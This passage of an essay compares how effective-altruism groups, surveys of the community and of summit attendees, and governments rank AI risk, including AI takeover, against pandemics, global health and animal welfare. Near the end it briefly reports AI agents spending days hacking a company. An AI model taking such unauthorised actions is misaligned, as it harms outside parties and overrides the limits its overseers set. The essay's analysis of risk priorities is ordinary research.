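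In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk over the following decade, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. If his rule for diminishing returns still held, raising spending from $50 million to $1 billion would do only about two and a half times as much good. Coefficient presumably thinks the rule is out of date. Berger says better AI systems have made safety experiments easier, so by early 2025 the field lacked money and talent more than ideas.

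### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has put AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016. That year it scored the problems numerically. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, its baseline assumptions made AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries, which came last. It later removed the scores because staff felt that the rough calculations weren't the basis for their views and looked more precise than they were. One staff member then became responsible for updating the previous ranking based on the opinions of colleagues and outside advisers.

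As of March 2026, 80,000 Hours ranks AI systems that seize power first, followed by people who use AI to seize power, and then catastrophic pandemics. War between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, global health and climate change rank lower. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in at least some ways, and explains how different assumptions would change it.

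| Assumptions | Likely top problems |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' own | AI, then pandemics |
| No concern for future generations or animals, but AI transforms the world, perhaps by 2030 | Plausibly still AI and pandemics |
| No special weight on AI, existential risk, future generations or speculative work | Factory farming and global health rise |
| The same, with no concern for animals either | Possibly global health |

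The second row shows that someone can reject longtermism and still put AI first if she expects advanced AI soon. The ranking therefore depends heavily on when people expect it to arrive, and those expectations have changed. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that laws and norms were not yet fixed, and that too few people were working on the risks. In early 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier. It gave neither period a probability above one half.

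A ranking also depends on how the list divides up the problems. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours made AI-enabled power grabs a separate entry near the top of its list and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It thought power grabs might deserve even more new workers than AI takeover because so few people worked on them, although it wasn't sure how likely power grabs were.

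Under its new strategy, 80,000 Hours does little or no new research on careers outside AI, and it expects those areas to become more neglected as a result. One critic accused it of treating the search for the best cause as finished. Koehler, replying for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that every organisation has to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. But an organisation can only find out that it chose the wrong goal if it keeps looking at the alternatives, and 80,000 Hours says its views on problems unrelated to AI probably won't stay current. A reader called untanglerfish proposed that it promise in advance to return to its broader work if, for example, AI models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said that it planned to identify such warning signs.

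### What the wider community thinks

Effective altruists are more divided than these two organisations might suggest. About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 community survey.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

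Global health dominated early surveys of the effective altruism community, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, and AI has since caught up. On average, respondents would give 37 per cent of the movement's resources to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes (which included global catastrophic risks) and 24 per cent to animals. AI and biosecurity grants made up about two-fifths of Coefficient's giving in 2025, so it favoured catastrophic risks only slightly more than the average respondent did.

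Highly engaged members gave 39 per cent to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to near-term human ones, while less engaged members gave 30 per cent to longtermist causes and 46 per cent to near-term human ones. People may come to care more about AI as they learn the arguments, or those who find the arguments unconvincing may drift away. One survey of current members can't distinguish between these explanations.

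### The summit survey of February 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for leaders in the field of existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent, with nine answers at 70 per cent or more.

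They didn't all have the same event in mind. One put extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or none of our values survived. Some of the futures included in these answers might not be existential catastrophes by Ord's definition.

The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033 (the mean was 2034), and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. Only 22 per cent of respondents put the chance at 50 per cent or more by 2030, but 73 per cent did by 2035. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25 per cent chance, the median was 2030. Several said they would have given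 earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6 per cent of the variation in those estimates.

The attendees then rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each area, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to take over scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Work on improving the future beyond mere survival scored +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, scored −0.14. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into misaligned AI takeover, and those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

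When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15 per cent. Attendees who wrote memos for the event agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. They disagreed about how well efforts to align AI were going, and about whether handing that research to AI systems was a real plan or just a hope.

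One commenter on the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook, then recommended memos by prominent members of that group, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed groups with different views, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented.

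The question about resources was also unclear. Some people may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and voted some things down. That confusion could easily produce a score as close to zero as −0.14. The survey is good evidence of what this circle believed in early 2026, but as an estimate of the risk it has the same selection problem as other surveys of safety specialists. The selection also affects the forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because someone who expects it in 2100 has less reason to work on it now.

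### Governments

In May 2023 Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement grouped AI with dangers that governments already plan for, but it did not rank them or give any probabilities, so someone who thought AI a tenth as dangerous as nuclear war could have signed it.

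In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks. Their departments turned to a research centre that RAND operates, and the resulting report (RAND, 2024) covers AI and five other threats. Its overall finding, that the total risk has been rising, doesn't show which threat is largest. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reports that the law defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Permanent disempowerment is therefore not an existential risk in American law, although it could count as a global catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harm to civilisation.

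The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how widely experts disagree about loss of control and gives no probability of its own.

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a confidential assessment that rates the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country. In 2023 the government added AI to the register as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens a country, as opposed to an acute one such as a terrorist attack. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that AI could also cause acute harm by making accidents and cyberattacks worse. In July 2025 the government published a separate study, *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 chronic risks in areas ranging from security to the economy.

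In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that AI is among the chronic risks and that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Official rankings differ from Ord's partly because officials use them for a different purpose. The register is for emergency planners, who need to know what to stockpile and practise in the next few years. A related assessment of health threats, UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025), looks five years ahead. Ord's 10 per cent for AI, if spread evenly over the century, would come to about 0.5 per cent in five years. If the danger comes in one transition in the late 2030s, a five-year assessment made in 2025 would include almost none of it.

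The scoring scale also affects the ranking. Suppose officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, with anything above 1,000 deaths scoring 5 for impact. A flood with a 20 per cent chance of killing 100 people might get 4 × 3, or 12. An AI catastrophe with a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone in Britain might get 1 × 5, or 5. The flood ranks higher, although its expected death toll is 20 and the AI catastrophe's is about 345,000. These scores are invented, but any scale with a maximum score has this problem. Leaving extinction off a list for emergency planners is defensible, since nobody would be left to carry out the plan, but it is harder to defend leaving out an AI system that escapes control and does serious damage that people could still contain.

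### The dispute over AI's share

Some effective altruists complain that AI has crowded out global health and animal welfare. The complaint is fairly strong for attention and careers, because 80,000 Hours has said the same about its own work, but it is weaker for money. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and it later raised this to $1 billion, about what it expects to spend on AI. It is also giving significantly more to farm animal welfare. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and had passed $400 million halfway through 2026.

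These increases show that global health funding has not shrunk, but they only partly answer the complaint. At $5,500 a life, the billion dollars for AI could have saved about 180,000 more people, if GiveWell had found enough programmes as cost-effective as its current ones. Berger acknowledges that some budget decisions between worldviews are still zero-sum. Coefficient also calls the GiveWell increase a one-off, made because it expects other donors to give much more to global health in future. The critics will have a stronger case if other donors don't give more and the money for AI keeps growing.

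Other critics think AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using probabilities of AI doom in policy, have argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They think this would give people time to correct mistakes, and they recommend that governments invest in general resilience. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* compares this view with the view that AI will become an autonomous power, and with a third view that many of its supposed abilities are illusory. The Federation uses the first two in its own analysis and warns that waiting for definitive evidence is itself risky.

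Coefficient mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, which few people would expect of a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies can prevent a repeat with better security, just as they would after any other break-in. Both views support some of the same spending, such as protection against cyberattacks and pandemics. They conflict most over whether to restrict AI development before anything terrible has happened.

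Others think AI risk still gets far too few resources. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 10,000 people worldwide who work on reducing it. One summit attendee wanted much more spent on slowing or pausing AI because every plan for developing it at full speed seemed so fragile. The $1.8 billion that grantmakers expect to give in 2026 is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of American GDP, a tiny fraction of the share that Jones's simulations recommended on average.

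The practical objection is that the field can't absorb money that fast. Coefficient says it is limited mainly by staff time, and it expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so it can concentrate on the most important ones. That is a reason to train people and found organisations before spending tens of billions, and Coefficient is trying to do both. This objection is weaker against those who want governments to act, because a law that slows AI development or requires safety tests could affect the whole industry before the field hires thousands of researchers.
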